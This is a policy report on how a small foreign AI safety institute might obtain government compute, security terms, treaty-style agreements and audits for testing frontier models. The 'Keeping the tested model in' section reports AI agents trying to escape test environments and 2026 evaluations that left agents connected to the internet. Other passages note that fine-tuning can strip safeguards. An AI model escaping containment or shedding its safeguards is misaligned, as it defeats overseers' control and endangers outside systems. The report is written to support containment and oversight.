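Governments built most of their public computing programmes for researchers at home, and a foreign institute can rarely apply to one directly.

The UK AI Research Resource includes the supercomputers Isambard-AI in Bristol, which has 5,448 Nvidia GPUs, and Dawn in Cambridge. The UK government's *AI open access call* (2026) offered projects between 50,000 and 1.4 million GPU-hours on Isambard-AI, so the invented request would only just have met the minimum. Only UK-based applicants were eligible, the priority areas were sciences such as fusion and medical research, and the call closed in July. Bristol Centre for Supercomputing's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI* lists two smaller routes, also for British organisations, of up to 10,000 and 20,000 GPU-hours. Projects on Dawn must take place in the UK and aim to benefit it, according to the University of Cambridge's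 *Access to Dawn*.

A foreign institute might still get access as a partner. The University of Bristol's *Schedule 1*, which contains the grant terms for Isambard-AI, names AI safety research as one of the machine's purposes and lists the government taskforce that became UK AISI among its intended users. The university's *Access Terms*, which users accept, let a project create accounts for employees of any institution named on the same grant, and they mention access from outside the UK. Joint research with UK AISI, such as the British and Canadian governments have promised each other, is therefore the most plausible route. The Bristol Centre for Supercomputing's *Frequently Asked Questions* warns that connecting from abroad may still fail for compliance or technical reasons that the operator can't fix.

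EuroHPC, the joint body that buys supercomputers for Europe, decides eligibility by the applicant's country and the machine's age. For machines acquired after 2020, applicants must be in the EU or in a country associated with one of two EU funding programmes, Horizon Europe and Digital Europe, according to EuroHPC JU's *Access to EuroHPC Systems*. Public authorities can apply. EuroHPC JU's separate country list for older machines includes the United Kingdom but no Network member outside Europe. The Fast Lane route covers requests of up to 50,000 GPU-hours, according to EXCELLERAT, a European supercomputing project. The invented request is exactly that size, but Fast Lane belongs to a track reserved for industry.

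The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) is open to US-based researchers at US institutions, including federal agencies, according to the NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Microsoft, a contributor, states the same rule. *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent*, a post on the grant-advice site Granted AI, reports that the programme became permanent in September 2026 and that eligibility is still limited to the United States.

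The Alignment Project, a research fund led by UK AISI, is the exception. It funds research on keeping AI systems under human control, and it can give researchers credits for commercial cloud services instead of time on a state's own machine. Amazon's cloud business offered up to £5 million of these credits at the launch, according to the UK government. Researchers anywhere in the world could apply to the first round (the AI Security Institute's *How to apply*). More than 800 applications came from 42 countries, and 60 projects received awards (the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*). The Canadian and Australian institutes are among the funders, so this is the closest Network members come to jointly paying for compute. Applications are closed, and the AI Security Institute considers a similar programme unlikely in 2026 (*The Alignment Project*).

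| Programme | Who may apply | Who checks | Main restrictions | Can a foreign institute apply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Research Resource (open access call) | UK-based researchers and organisations | The research funder UKRI checks eligibility, other applicants score the proposals, and UKRI and the science ministry decide | Approved project only, no commercial use | No, though it may be able to join a British partner's project |
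| EuroHPC (machines acquired after 2020) | Researchers, companies and public authorities in the EU or associated countries | EuroHPC, with reviews that differ by call | Users must acknowledge the resource, report on their work and help publicise it | Only if its country is associated |
| NAIRR | US-based researchers at US institutions | Staff from several computing sites | Extra rules for individual machines, no proprietary information in proposals | No |
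| Alignment Project (first round) | Research bodies, non-profits and some companies worldwide | The project team, then an independent panel | Agreed research costs only | Yes, if it counted as an eligible research body |

The Alignment Project checked applicants' legal registration and finances, and would reject them for financial instability, fraud risk or ineligibility, according to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025). It reserved the right to check further but didn't specify how. EuroHPC JU decides its smallest requests within two working days, after an eligibility check and a technical check. None of these checks resembles a security inspection. That is reasonable for ordinary science, but a host that gives a foreign government's institute access to test dangerous abilities will have to add checks of its own.

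### Controls from login to deletion

Isambard-AI has the most detailed public rules of the four, and they are a useful starting point for a host government.

Users log in through their home institution's system, which the cluster relies on to confirm who they are. The Bristol Centre for Supercomputing's *Acceptable Use Policy* gives every user a separate account for each project and forbids sharing it. Staff who leave their institution lose their account, because the institution has to accept liability for what they do. This works well if the institution manages its logins well, but otherwise a password stolen from a small office abroad may give an attacker access to a national supercomputer. The operator "may" ask for a second login factor, and a host should make that compulsory for foreign members. The host should also approve each person by name, since the project's leader can otherwise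 invite collaborators without asking.

The next control is to approve each user's stated purpose and allow only the project described in the application. The terms forbid commercial use, sending malicious software and trying to get around the machine's security. A separate rule bans mining cryptocurrency except for approved research. These rules could also block a legitimate safety test. To test whether a model can write an attack program, an institute must ask the model for something close to what the terms prohibit, so it needs written permission that describes the test.

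Separation keeps users from accessing each other's work. *Federated Single Sign-On and Zero Trust Co-design for AI and HPC* (Williams, 2024) describes a design for Isambard that separates users from administrators and grants access project by project. According to the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing's *Project Policies*, users can't see each other's jobs or obtain administrator rights, and only a project's members can open its storage. But large AI jobs run directly on the hardware for speed, so the operator can't easily give each user a separate virtual machine, as a commercial cloud might. Each Isambard-AI node has four GPUs, and a job can use just one of them. For a sensitive project, the host should reserve whole nodes so that nobody outside the project can run programs on the same node.

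Limits on data leaving the machine are weaker. The terms allow users to send and receive data only at locations that the university or the funder has approved. Users agree to this, but the machine doesn't appear to enforce it. The operator's advice pages explain what to do when Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, slows downloads to the cluster, so programs on the cluster can evidently reach the internet.

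Stricter designs exist for environments that hold medical and other confidential data. The Alan Turing Institute, a British research institute for data science and AI, divides the work of running such an environment among three organisations. The first approves the project, the second accredits researchers and manages what leaves the environment, and the third hosts the hardware and isolates it from other tenants. A host could use the same division for a visiting safety institute and have its own national institute check results before they leave.

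The operator also keeps logs. According to the University of Bristol's *Data Privacy Policy*, these include account names, the network addresses people connect from, times, and traces of what users did on the system. The operator keeps most system logs for up to five years. Under the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing's *Shared Responsibility Model*, the operator protects the buildings, hardware and network, but users protect their own data and programs and monitor them for incidents. A 20-person institute would have to find someone to do this monitoring.

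When a project ends, its members have 30 days to copy their data back before they lose access and the operator deletes whatever remains in the project's storage. This is suitable for most research, but it would also let members copy a dangerous model that has lost its safeguards. The institute should delete such a model before the 30 days begin, and the host should check that it has been deleted. User data is not backed up, though the logs remain.

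### Logs and confidential research

A host needs logs to detect a stolen account or a project that has strayed from its purpose. A safety institute may want to keep some of the information in those logs private, especially its test questions and any results that describe how to bypass a model's filters.

Operators can collect information about users' work as well as their hours. Bristol can ask users for information about what they have put on the machine, and it may share that material with the funder or with a British government authority that requires it. It also passes information to funders, cybersecurity partners and users' home institutions. The Alan Turing Institute reserves the right to monitor any data or software that users store on its research computing service. A foreign institute that uses such a machine should assume that the host government can find out what it is working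 on.

Confidential plans may leak even earlier, through the application. In the British open access call, each applicant reviewed up to five other applications, so another research group or a company could have read the institute's plan. Staff from several sites read NAIRR requests, so the NAIRR Pilot tells applicants to leave out proprietary information. The British funder publishes the contents of funded proposals and is subject to freedom of information law. The institute should therefore write a public description of the project and separately give the details of any dangerous test to a few named officials.

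Publication rules can also conflict with security. Bristol's terms require users to share useful results with the public, and EuroHPC expects its users to help publicise their work. Both rules make sense for publicly funded science, but following them literally could mean publishing a working method for removing a model's safeguards. The host and the institute need to agree beforehand which results stay confidential.

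One workable compromise is for the host to log activity by default but read content only after a specific warning sign. The host would log who logged in, how many processors they used, which outside addresses their programs contacted and how much data left the system. Whenever it opened prompts, answers or training data, someone from the institute would be present and the host would record what was read. The host would delete the logs in less than five years.

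This arrangement would miss some misuse. A host that sees only processor use can hardly distinguish training a model to answer chemistry questions from training it to help with a chemical weapon. To reduce this risk, the institute can give the host a list of the models and datasets it will load, with a digital fingerprint of each file. The host can then check, without reading the questions, that no other files are loaded. If an institute refuses to provide this list, it is asking for more trust than the host would usually give its own researchers.

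Classified work doesn't belong on such a machine. Bristol's terms allow material only up to OFFICIAL, the lowest British classification, and leave it to users to add protection for the more sensitive material within that level.

### What 50,000 GPU-hours can do

Officials may worry that a member could use a large quota to train a powerful model of its own. The arithmetic suggests otherwise. Suppose each GPU does 4×10^14 useful operations a second, which is about 40% of the rated speed of a recent Nvidia chip. Then

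50,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 4×10^14 operations ≈ 7×10^22 operations.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing, estimates that OpenAI used about 2×10^25 operations to train GPT-4, which came out in 2023. The invented quota is under 0.4% of that. The largest award in the British open access call, 1.4 million GPU-hours, would provide about a tenth of the compute used to train GPT-4, and the call's whole budget of 8 million GPU-hours would provide a little over half. The assumed speed could be wrong by a factor of two or three without changing the conclusion.

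Changing an existing model takes far less compute. A common rule of thumb is that training needs six operations per model parameter for each token, or piece of a word, in the training text. Llama 3.1 405B, the published model from the Network's first joint exercise, has 405 billion parameters. Fine-tuning all of it on 10 million tokens, several million words, would need about 2.4×10^19 operations, or about 17 GPU-hours at the assumed speed. Real runs waste some time and testers usually repeat them, but the quota would cover the work hundreds of times over.

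A few harmful examples can undo the safety training of some models, so the institute could produce a version without safeguards in the first days of its project, as could anyone who stole one of its logins. Running a model also takes little compute. Producing one token takes roughly two operations per parameter, so even at a tenth of the assumed speed, the quota would give about 9 billion tokens of output from the same Llama model, enough for a very large number of attempts at a difficult task.

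A smaller quota would do little to prevent harm. Cutting the request from 50,000 hours to 5,000 would make useful research harder but still leave plenty for fine-tuning. The host learns more by asking which models the institute will load, what data it will train them on, and where the fine-tuned versions will go.

Sharing compute adds limited danger when the model is already public, because a criminal can download Llama and rent processors to retrain it without using a government's cluster. Part of the host's concern is its own responsibility for supplying the machines. The host also has to consider what an institute may add to the public model, such as unpublished data on pathogens or a particularly effective training method. The result could be more dangerous than anything a stranger could make from the same model.

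### Keeping the tested model in

Security rules for clusters are mostly designed to stop human attackers. But an AI agent being tested can also look for a way out of the test environment by itself, sometimes because its task rewards it for breaking into computer systems. The environment therefore has to contain the model as well as block outsiders.

Several evaluations in 2026 failed to do this. In the cases Anthropic disclosed in July, the configuration left the test environments connected to the internet. In August, Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. UK AISI's 2026 evaluations also included a set of 122 runs in which the environment let agents reach outside systems.

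Both organisations have far more experience with such tests than a 20-person institute does. The number of runs also matters. A gap that a model finds in only one run out of fifty probably won't show up in a few trial runs, but it probably will in a full evaluation, because a quota of 45,000 GPU-hours allows many runs.

By default, a research cluster is poorly suited to containing an AI agent under test. Isambard-AI's users expect to download software and models from the internet, and the operator's advice covers remote connections that start from the compute nodes. An agent under test would have the same connections unless someone closed them. The host should therefore make the Network's advice to disable unneeded internet access a condition of using shared compute, and should block the connection itself rather than rely on a setting that the institute controls.

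The institute has its own reasons to want a strong barrier. Under Bristol's terms, users are responsible for everything that happens under their account, whether or not they authorised it, and must cover claims by third parties. If an agent damaged a hospital's real computers during a test, the institute could have to pay for the damage. The attack would also appear in the hospital's records as coming from the host government's cluster, which might cause diplomatic difficulties between allies.

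Isolation makes some tests less realistic. An agent that can't install software or look anything up may fail for reasons unrelated to its ability, and the institute could underestimate the danger. The usual remedy is to put copies of the necessary software, documents and target systems inside the environment. Building these copies takes time, and they never match the real internet completely. If a test needs a live connection, the host can allow a short list of addresses and have a person approve anything else. The host can also refuse the connection, and a cautious host probably would for a test of hacking ability.

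Before the first run, someone who did not build the environment should try to reach an outside address from the same account and the same kind of job that the model will use. The attempt should fail and set off an alarm. The institute should repeat the check whenever it changes the configuration, because a new tool or network setting can reopen a route out. The environment should contain no real passwords or keys, so that a model that gets out has nothing to log in with. A person also has to be able to stop a run quickly, because Isambard-AI lets jobs run for up to 24 hours, far longer than GPT-6.2 Astra needed for the British test.

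### Conditions for the member

The host can set conditions according to the work. The following illustrative scheme assumes that the host, the developer and their governments do not object in principle.

| Work on the cluster | What the host should require |
|---|---|
| Running or studying a published model that has no tools | Named users, a second login factor, an approved project description, activity logs, deletion at the end |
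| Fine-tuning a published model in a way that may remove its safeguards | As above, plus whole nodes, a list of models and datasets, a check on results before they leave, and deletion of the new version before the accounts close |
| Testing agents | As above, plus no connection to the internet, an independent check of the barrier before the first run, and someone on call who can stop the test |
| Running an unreleased model | The developer's permission and the protection its weights require, otherwise no access |

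The scheme requires much less of the institute than the developer did. Nobody needs a security clearance for the first two rows, although the host may want to check users' nationalities against its chip supplier's conditions. The ISO/IEC 27001 certificate is more useful here than it was for model weights, because the host depends on the institute to run the institute's login system properly and to close the accounts of people who leave. The host should confirm that the certificate covers the login system.

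In the invented case, the official could suggest that the host release the 45,000 hours in stages. The first 5,000 would go to running the published model without tools. The host could then compare the logs with the project description, and the institute would find out whether its staff can work from abroad. Fine-tuning would follow once the parties had agreed on how to check results and delete the new versions.

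If the host can't disconnect part of its cluster from the internet, the agent tests should move elsewhere. They could run in the simulated hospital network on the developer's machines, if the developer agrees to run the published model there as well. The rest of the research can start without waiting for the agent tests.

The institute should also plan for interruptions. The British government reserves the right to pause projects on its AI machines for urgent national needs, and other hosts will probably want the same right. Because Isambard-AI doesn't back up users' data, the institute should regularly save the results it is allowed to keep to an approved location. It should also ask the host how much notice it would get and whether unused hours would carry over.

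## Agree the standard between governments

The developer and the cluster's owner have written different security conditions for the same 20-person institute, and the next provider may write a third set. Governments could avoid some of this work by agreeing on a standard and practising mutual recognition, which means accepting another country's security certificate or clearance instead of doing their own check. They first have to decide who sets the requirement.

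### Four ways to set the requirement

Each provider currently sets its own terms, even with the American institute, which had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access*. A provider knows its own model best and can tighten its terms overnight, and a member that objects can negotiate or go without access. Omran Sharaf, a minister in the United Arab Emirates, wants trusted partners to help set the rules "rather than having something that gets imposed", according to Ya Libnan's *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), which reprints an Axios story.

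The Network's ten members could instead agree on a common minimum. Each would have a say, including those with no domestic frontier developer, but if every member had to consent, any one of them could block a stricter rule. Members could avoid this veto by agreeing on a scale of security levels without fixing which level is required. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), from the Washington think tank CSIS, suggests a similar approach to AI safety, in which governments share definitions but differ in strictness, as they already do for cars and aircraft. For security, members would agree on what SL2 requires, and each provider would decide when to ask for it.

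An outside body could also write the standard. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, proposes that neutral third parties such as RAND bring governments and industry together to write it. It also proposes that governments test requirements in pilot programmes, for example with breach exercises. Those who attend the meetings would have the most influence, and a small institute may not be able to spare anyone. The standard would have no force until a provider or a government adopted it.

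Finally, governments can sign a security agreement, a binding commitment on how each will protect sensitive material received from the other. It is the hardest of the four options to change, but the only one that gives a government a formal promise to rely on.

| Who sets the requirement | Who has a say | How fast it can change | What happens when a member objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each provider | The provider, and sometimes its government | Within a day | The member negotiates or goes without access |
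| The members together | All ten members | Months at best, longer if all must consent | The member may block the change, but providers can still ask for more |
| An outside standards body | The experts, companies and governments that take part | Months for a research organisation, often years for a formal standard | The member can ignore the standard, but providers may still demand it |
| Governments, by binding agreement | The governments that sign | Often more than a year, unless a technical annex can change separately | The member can refuse to sign, or leave after a notice period |

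Governments have long experience of sharing dangerous or secret things with each other, and their existing arrangements combine these methods.

### Classified information in NATO

NATO's members protect each other's secrets under a short treaty, the *Agreement between the Parties to the North Atlantic Treaty*. Each country appoints a national security authority and applies standards that ensure "a common degree of protection". Each government must clear its own nationals before they start work that may involve information classified CONFIDENTIAL or above, and must cooperate when another member asks for help with its clearances. Recipients may use the information only for the alliance's purposes and may not pass it outside NATO without the consent of the originator, the party it came from.

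The treaty obliges its members to set security standards but contains no details about locks or encryption, so the members can update the standards without ratifying a new treaty.

The rule on consent covers only disclosure outside the alliance, so the Network couldn't copy it unchanged. Under the same wording, an institute could pass an unreleased model's answers to the other members without asking the developer. An agreement on atomic information (NATO, 1965) gives the provider much more control, letting the United States decide how far its information spreads among the members and which categories of people may see it.

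The 1997 treaty is an imperfect precedent for AI, mainly because of ownership. It protects information that a government or NATO has classified and marked, whereas an unreleased model usually belongs to a company. A government can promise to protect a model it receives, but not to hand over one it doesn't own. A treaty between two governments also doesn't bind the developer, so the developer needs its own contract with the institute.

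### AUKUS and comparable controls

AUKUS is a security partnership between Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States. American companies normally need a licence to export defence technology, even to allies. In December 2023 Congress instructed the president to lift this requirement for Australia and the United Kingdom once each had export controls comparable to the American ones and a similar exemption for American exports.

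The procedure is set out in federal law, in the U.S. Code. If a country falls short, the president must explain in writing which elements are missing, what the country must do about them, and how the United States is helping. The president must reassess the country at least every 120 days, and the exemption starts as soon as the country passes. The US government announced on 15 August 2024 that both countries had passed. By then Australia had introduced new export controls, according to a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, *DDTC Publishes ITAR Amendments to Implement the AUKUS Exemption* (2024).

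The exemption excludes a list of sensitive technologies and covers only organisations that both the American and the partner government have approved. More than 700 Australian and British organisations had been approved by the end of 2025, according to the U.S. Department of State's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2025). A British company still needs American permission to send American equipment on to a fourth country. The rules do accept an Australian or British security clearance for certain dual nationals who handle classified equipment.

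Network members would gain most from the duty to give reasons. If a similar law had covered AI models in 2026, the Australian agencies that lost access to Mythos would have been entitled to an explanation and a new decision within 120 days.

AUKUS also shows that governments can build a scheme around privately owned technology, although the exemption only removes the need for a licence. It doesn't oblige any company to export, and a developer could still refuse access under an AI version. The American finding is also limited to a country's export laws. An institute in a country with excellent laws could still leave its server room unlocked, so a provider of AI models would need evidence about the institute itself.

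### Nuclear supply and physical protection

The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which had 48 member governments in 2016, makes physical protection a condition of transfer. Its guidelines, which the International Atomic Energy Agency circulated in *Communication received from the Permanent Mission of the Republic of Korea* (2016), cover an agreed list of nuclear materials, equipment and technology.

Under the guidelines, protection should follow the IAEA's recommendations. The supplier and the recipient agree on the level of protection, and the recipient's government is responsible for implementing it. Any supplier may add its own conditions. The rules are stricter for uranium enrichment plants because these plants can also produce material for weapons. Before supplying one, a government should satisfy itself that the recipient's security is "equivalent or superior to their own".

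The arrangement therefore combines an outside body's recommendations, a common minimum among suppliers, an agreement with each recipient and room for national additions. A similar combination could work for AI. RAND's levels could serve as the outside recommendations, the Network could agree on how to interpret them, and the two governments concerned could choose the level for each project.

The guidelines also recommend supplying enrichment equipment "under conditions that do not permit or enable replication". A recipient can then use the plant without learning how to build another. The locked-down workstation in the invented case similarly lets testers use the model without being able to copy it.

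If the IAEA can no longer apply its safeguards and the recipient rejects other ways of verifying peaceful use, the supplier can ask for the items back. This remedy would be almost useless for model weights, because an institute could return the disk and keep a copy.

The nuclear model fits chips better because chips are physical objects that an owner can count. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that each dual-use good on the suppliers' lists has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain depend on one to three companies. A few governments could therefore control who gets advanced chips.

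### Keeping up with the threat

All three precedents change slowly. The NATO treaty replaced a 1952 agreement. Its members concluded it in March 1997, and it entered into force in August 1998, according to a record of NATO's *Agreement between the Parties to the North Atlantic Treaty* (1997). The final regulation for the AUKUS exemption came about two years after the law. The Nuclear Suppliers Group reviews its special arrangements for enrichment every five years and needs unanimous consent to change its guidelines.

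An agreement that listed specific security products or fixed one level of protection for every model could be out of date before it took effect, because AI models improve so quickly. In June 2026 the Five Eyes intelligence agencies said of AI's effect on cyberattacks that "the timeline is not years, it is months" (quoted in The Decoder's *Five Eyes intelligence alliance says frontier AI models could reshape offensive cyber*).

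The usual remedy is to put lasting duties in the main text of the agreement and technical details in an annex that officials can amend. The duties would include protecting the material and asking before sharing it, and the annex would specify rooms, devices and logins. But a government would be signing without knowing what the annex might require in two years, or what that would cost. To limit this risk, the agreement could let the provider tighten a condition immediately for a short period, after which the change would lapse unless both governments confirmed it.

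### Proposals for allied partnerships

Some proposals go well beyond a security agreement. Belfield describes an International AI Agency that would harmonise and monitor national rules and could grow partly out of the Network. Only countries with certified rules could import the most advanced chips. He also proposes that the United States, its allies and companies train frontier models together at facilities with extensive security controls.

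The joint project would reduce the ownership problem, because the allies would have a share in the model instead of having to ask a company for access. Belfield's scheme also gives countries a strong reason to accept demanding rules, because those that complied would get the chips. The Network currently lacks such an incentive. Belfield acknowledges that building such institutions may take years or decades. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that international proposals of this kind are still concepts or in early negotiation, and depend on technical tools that are not yet good enough, such as reliable metering on chips.

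Political partnerships are easier to form, but they don't necessarily bring access to models. In June 2026 the European Union and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure AI supply chains and critical minerals, while the White House was restricting their access to frontier models. The Atlantic Council's *Allies and partners* calls for coalitions, interoperable standards and shared public institutions among allies. These aims are reasonable, but they include little that an official could put in a contract.

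The British and Canadian partnership of October 2026 is closer to what the invented institute needs. The two governments plan to develop interoperable security standards "to enable recognition", according to their statement in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain* (2026). They also plan to use Five Eyes channels for sensitive reports. Recognition between Britain and Canada would not require an American developer to accept either country's checks. Six of the Network's ten members are outside the Five Eyes, so the full Network would need another channel for sensitive reports.

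### Whether a common standard would end duplicate checks

An institute that works with three developers may have to answer three sets of nearly identical security questions. CSIS similarly notes that proving a product safe by ten metrics in ten jurisdictions can be prohibitively expensive. A single check would help small institutes most, because the same few people have to fill in every form.

AUKUS suggests that a common standard reduces duplicate checks without ending them. The American aerospace industry's association asked the State Department, in comments on the draft regulation, to give "full faith and credit" to the finding that the partners' controls were comparable (AIA, 2024). Approved organisations can now trade many items without a licence for each one. But the US government kept its lists of approved users and excluded technologies, and reminded exporters that other American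 requirements still applied. In 2025, Congress amended the law so that it no longer has to be notified of certain exports under the exemption, according to the U.S. Code.

If all ten members must agree on a common standard, it could fall to whatever the least demanding member will accept, because some members have far less money and experience than others. The Nuclear Suppliers Group limits this risk by letting each supplier add conditions. But each added condition needs its own check, which brings back some of the duplication a common standard is meant to remove.

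Another objection is that the common standard would reproduce the provider's rules. AUKUS offers fairly strong evidence for this. The U.S. Code tests a partner's controls against American law, including whether the partner requires American approval before re-exporting American equipment. Australia and the United Kingdom both had to meet this test. Some governments will resist similar demands for AI. A European Commission spokesperson said in July 2026 that the EU's "sovereign legislation is not up for negotiation", although he was speaking about technology talks in general.

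Most of the unreleased models that members want to test are American, so an agreed standard will probably resemble what American developers and officials already want. It could still be an improvement for members, because they would know the requirements in advance, the same requirements would apply to everyone, and a refusal would have to come with reasons. Members can also ask for something in return, as the United States did when it required its partners to exempt American exports. For example, they might ask for a decision by a fixed date.

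A common scale of security levels with shared evidence therefore seems more useful than a single minimum for all access. Providers could accept one another's checks for the lower levels, where RAND found broad agreement on the measures, and keep their own checks for access to model weights. The institute would then answer the routine questions once for all providers, and no provider would have to lower its requirements for its most dangerous models.

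### What the agreement should contain

An agreement needs at least seven clauses. The 1997 NATO treaty has none on disputes or regular review, so the official has to look elsewhere for those.

| Clause | What it should settle | Useful precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Which models, answers, notes and compute it covers, for what purpose, and whether it covers new versions made from the original | NATO limits use to agreed purposes. The nuclear rules also cover some items made with supplied technology |
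| Permitted users | Who may have access and whose background check counts | AUKUS uses a list of approved organisations. NATO relies on each government to clear its own nationals |
| Onward sharing | Who must consent before anything reaches another agency, member or contractor | NATO requires the originator's consent for disclosure outside the alliance |
| Incident notice | What counts as an incident, whom to call and how quickly | None of the three gives a deadline suited to a stolen login, so the parties have to set one |
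| Review date | When the parties revisit the conditions and who can change the annex | AUKUS reassesses a country that has failed at least every 120 days |
| Disputes | Who decides, by when, and what happens to access meanwhile | Nuclear suppliers consult promptly and consider suspending transfers |
| Exit | How much notice a party gives and which duties continue afterwards | NATO requires a year's notice and preserves existing obligations |

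The exit clause needs the most adaptation. A developer is unlikely to leave accounts open for a year after its government has withdrawn. The agreement can let the developer close accounts immediately but require the institute to keep protecting its notes and results.

The incident clause should cover suspected as well as confirmed incidents, since an institute may need weeks to establish what an attacker did. If a login is stolen, the official could ask for a phone call within an hour and a written account within three days. A longer deadline would be enough for a lost page of test scores.

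### Three clauses for the invented case

Suppose the institute's government and the US government are willing to sign a short agreement about the hospital test. The work on the cluster needs only a contract with the cluster's owner, because it uses a published model. The nuclear guidelines similarly exempt technology in the public domain.

The substance of three clauses might be as follows. This is invented text for illustration and would need a lawyer's attention.

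1. Permitted users: Only the four testers named in the annex may use the model or read its stored answers. The institute's government checks their backgrounds by the method in the annex, and the US government accepts the result without repeating the check. Either government may object to a name within ten working days and must give a reason. The annex lists every nationality that each tester holds.

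2. Onward sharing: The institute may not give the model's answers, the testers' notes or a fine-tuned version to anyone outside the list without written consent from the developer and the US government. The ban covers other agencies of the institute's own government and other members of the Network. The institute may share scores and error counts freely. It may also warn both governments at once if it finds an immediate danger to life. If a law obliges the institute to disclose anything else, it tells the developer beforehand.

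3. Review date: The two governments review the annex every 120 days, and again before the testers use a more capable model. The US government may tighten a condition immediately if it states the reason and what the institute must do to comply. The change lapses after 30 days unless both governments confirm it.

The first clause applies mutual recognition on a small scale. The US government has to trust another government's check of four people, which is easier than trusting that government's whole clearance system. It might still refuse, in which case the two governments could require clearances they already recognise under another agreement, if they have one, but the testers would probably have to wait longer.

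The institute's own government may dislike the second clause most. Its intelligence agencies might want to know how the model broke into the simulated hospital, and the clause bars them from learning this unless the developer and the US government consent. Without this limit, the developer might reasonably see the institute as a way for a foreign state to learn how to use its model for attacks. The exception for scores lets the institute tell the public and its colleagues in the Network whether the model is dangerous without publishing the method of attack.

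The third clause gives the institute a little more certainty, but it covers only the conditions that the institute itself must meet. The US government could still suspend access over a wider national security concern, as it did in June 2026. The institute's government should therefore ask the US to promise written reasons and a date for a new decision with any suspension. The US government may be reluctant to limit itself in this way for a model that could help hackers, even though it accepted similar duties under AUKUS.

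The developer should then repeat all three clauses in its contract with the institute. If the contract and the agreement conflict, the testers should follow the stricter one until the parties resolve the difference.

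## Check that members meet the standard, and end access when they do not

The institute in the invented case has signed an agreement that calls for background checks, dedicated laptops, a locked room and one encrypted machine for results. The developer has no evidence yet that any of this is in place. The official has to decide how to check, who should do it, and what happens if the institute falls short later. Checks also reduce the institute's secrecy, because an inspector who looks closely enough to be convinced learns how the institute works.

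### Six ways to check

| Check | What it shows | What it can miss | What the inspected state gives away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-declaration | The institute's own view of its security | Mistakes, optimism and lies | Almost nothing |
| Document review | Whether written rules and plans cover the requirements | Rules that nobody follows | Network diagrams, staff roles, known gaps |
| Independent audit | Whether the measures worked on the days the auditors looked | Anything outside the audit's scope, and later changes | System settings and interviews, often to a private firm |
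| Simulated attack | Whether a skilled team could break in within its time and rules | Methods the team didn't try, and attackers with more patience | A list of working ways in |
| Inspection by another government | Conditions at the sites the member has declared | Undeclared sites, and anything staged for the visit | The building, its routines and its staff, perhaps also the work of other agencies |
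| Technical proof from hardware | Which software a particular machine is running | People, paper, screens, and machines outside the scheme | Software versions, and little else if the design is good |

The table lists the checks roughly from least to most assurance. Hardware can give better evidence than an inspector about the software on a server, but it gives no evidence about who has a key to the room. Most requests need a combination of checks.

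Self-declaration works best when false statements carry a large penalty. On 3 November 2026 the US Department of Justice announced that two related defence suppliers, ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace, would pay $13 million to settle a case about their cybersecurity. The department alleged that they had lacked required security plans, left some controls incomplete and submitted inaccurate self-assessments, according to Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026). The claims covered January 2018 to October 2024, and the department didn't identify any cyberattack or breach. The settlement doesn't establish that the allegations were true, but if they were, inaccurate declarations went uncorrected for years.

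A document review would probably have exposed the missing plans quickly, since a reviewer only has to ask for them. The American government could also pursue these companies under its own law. A developer would find it much harder to recover money from a foreign government's institute, so the institute's signature alone gives less assurance than a domestic supplier's.

In a simulated attack, a team with permission tries to break in, for example by sending the testers fake emails or talking its way into the locked room. A successful attack reveals a weakness the institute can fix, but the developer learns less from a failed one, because the team may have had only two weeks and had to obey the law, while an intelligence service can take years and break the law. The team's report would also be very useful to a spy. A government that doesn't want foreigners to hold it can use its own team and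 tell the developer only how serious each weakness was and whether the institute has fixed it, but the developer then has to trust that team.

### CMMC, the American scheme for defence suppliers

The US defence department has tried to run several of these checks on very many organisations. Its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which dates from 2020, verifies that suppliers protect sensitive but unclassified information. A 2021 revision cut the certification levels from five to three, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements*.

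| CMMC level | Information the supplier handles | What it must do | Who assesses it under the full scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Non-public information about a contract | Basic measures, such as limiting who can log in and blocking malicious code | The supplier |
| 2 | Controlled unclassified information, such as technical drawings | Meet the 110 requirements of NIST SP 800-171 | The supplier or an accredited private assessor, depending on the contract |
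| 3 | Some controlled unclassified information that needs more protection | Meet further requirements | The department's own assessment centre |

Officials may not award or extend a contract with a CMMC requirement unless the supplier has a current passing result, according to the Federal Register's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024). Brillient (2026), a technology company that obtained a Level 2 certificate in November, says the certificate requires a fresh assessment every three years and a yearly statement that the company still complies. Each private assessment firm must have its results checked by a qualified person who wasn't on the assessment team, according to the online federal code, the eCFR.

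Most of the outside checking is on hold. The department planned to introduce the scheme in phases, which are stages of the timetable and separate from the levels (National Law Review, *CMMC Phase 2*). Phase 1 began in November 2025 and relied on self-assessment. Phase 2 would have brought in private assessors from 10 November 2026, but the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the defence department) suspended it on 13 July (*Forging the Arsenal of Freedom*, 2026). Under a memo of 3 September, contracting officers must remove outside assessments from existing contracts as well as new ones (MeriTalk, *DOD Codifies Pause of CMMC Phase 2*).

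Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reports that a task force set out short- and medium-term steps in October. But the pause was still in force when small suppliers testified to Congress on 18 November. Suppliers must still protect the information during the pause. According to Mondaq's *Pentagon Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements And Launches Review*, they assess themselves and the government carries out selected checks.

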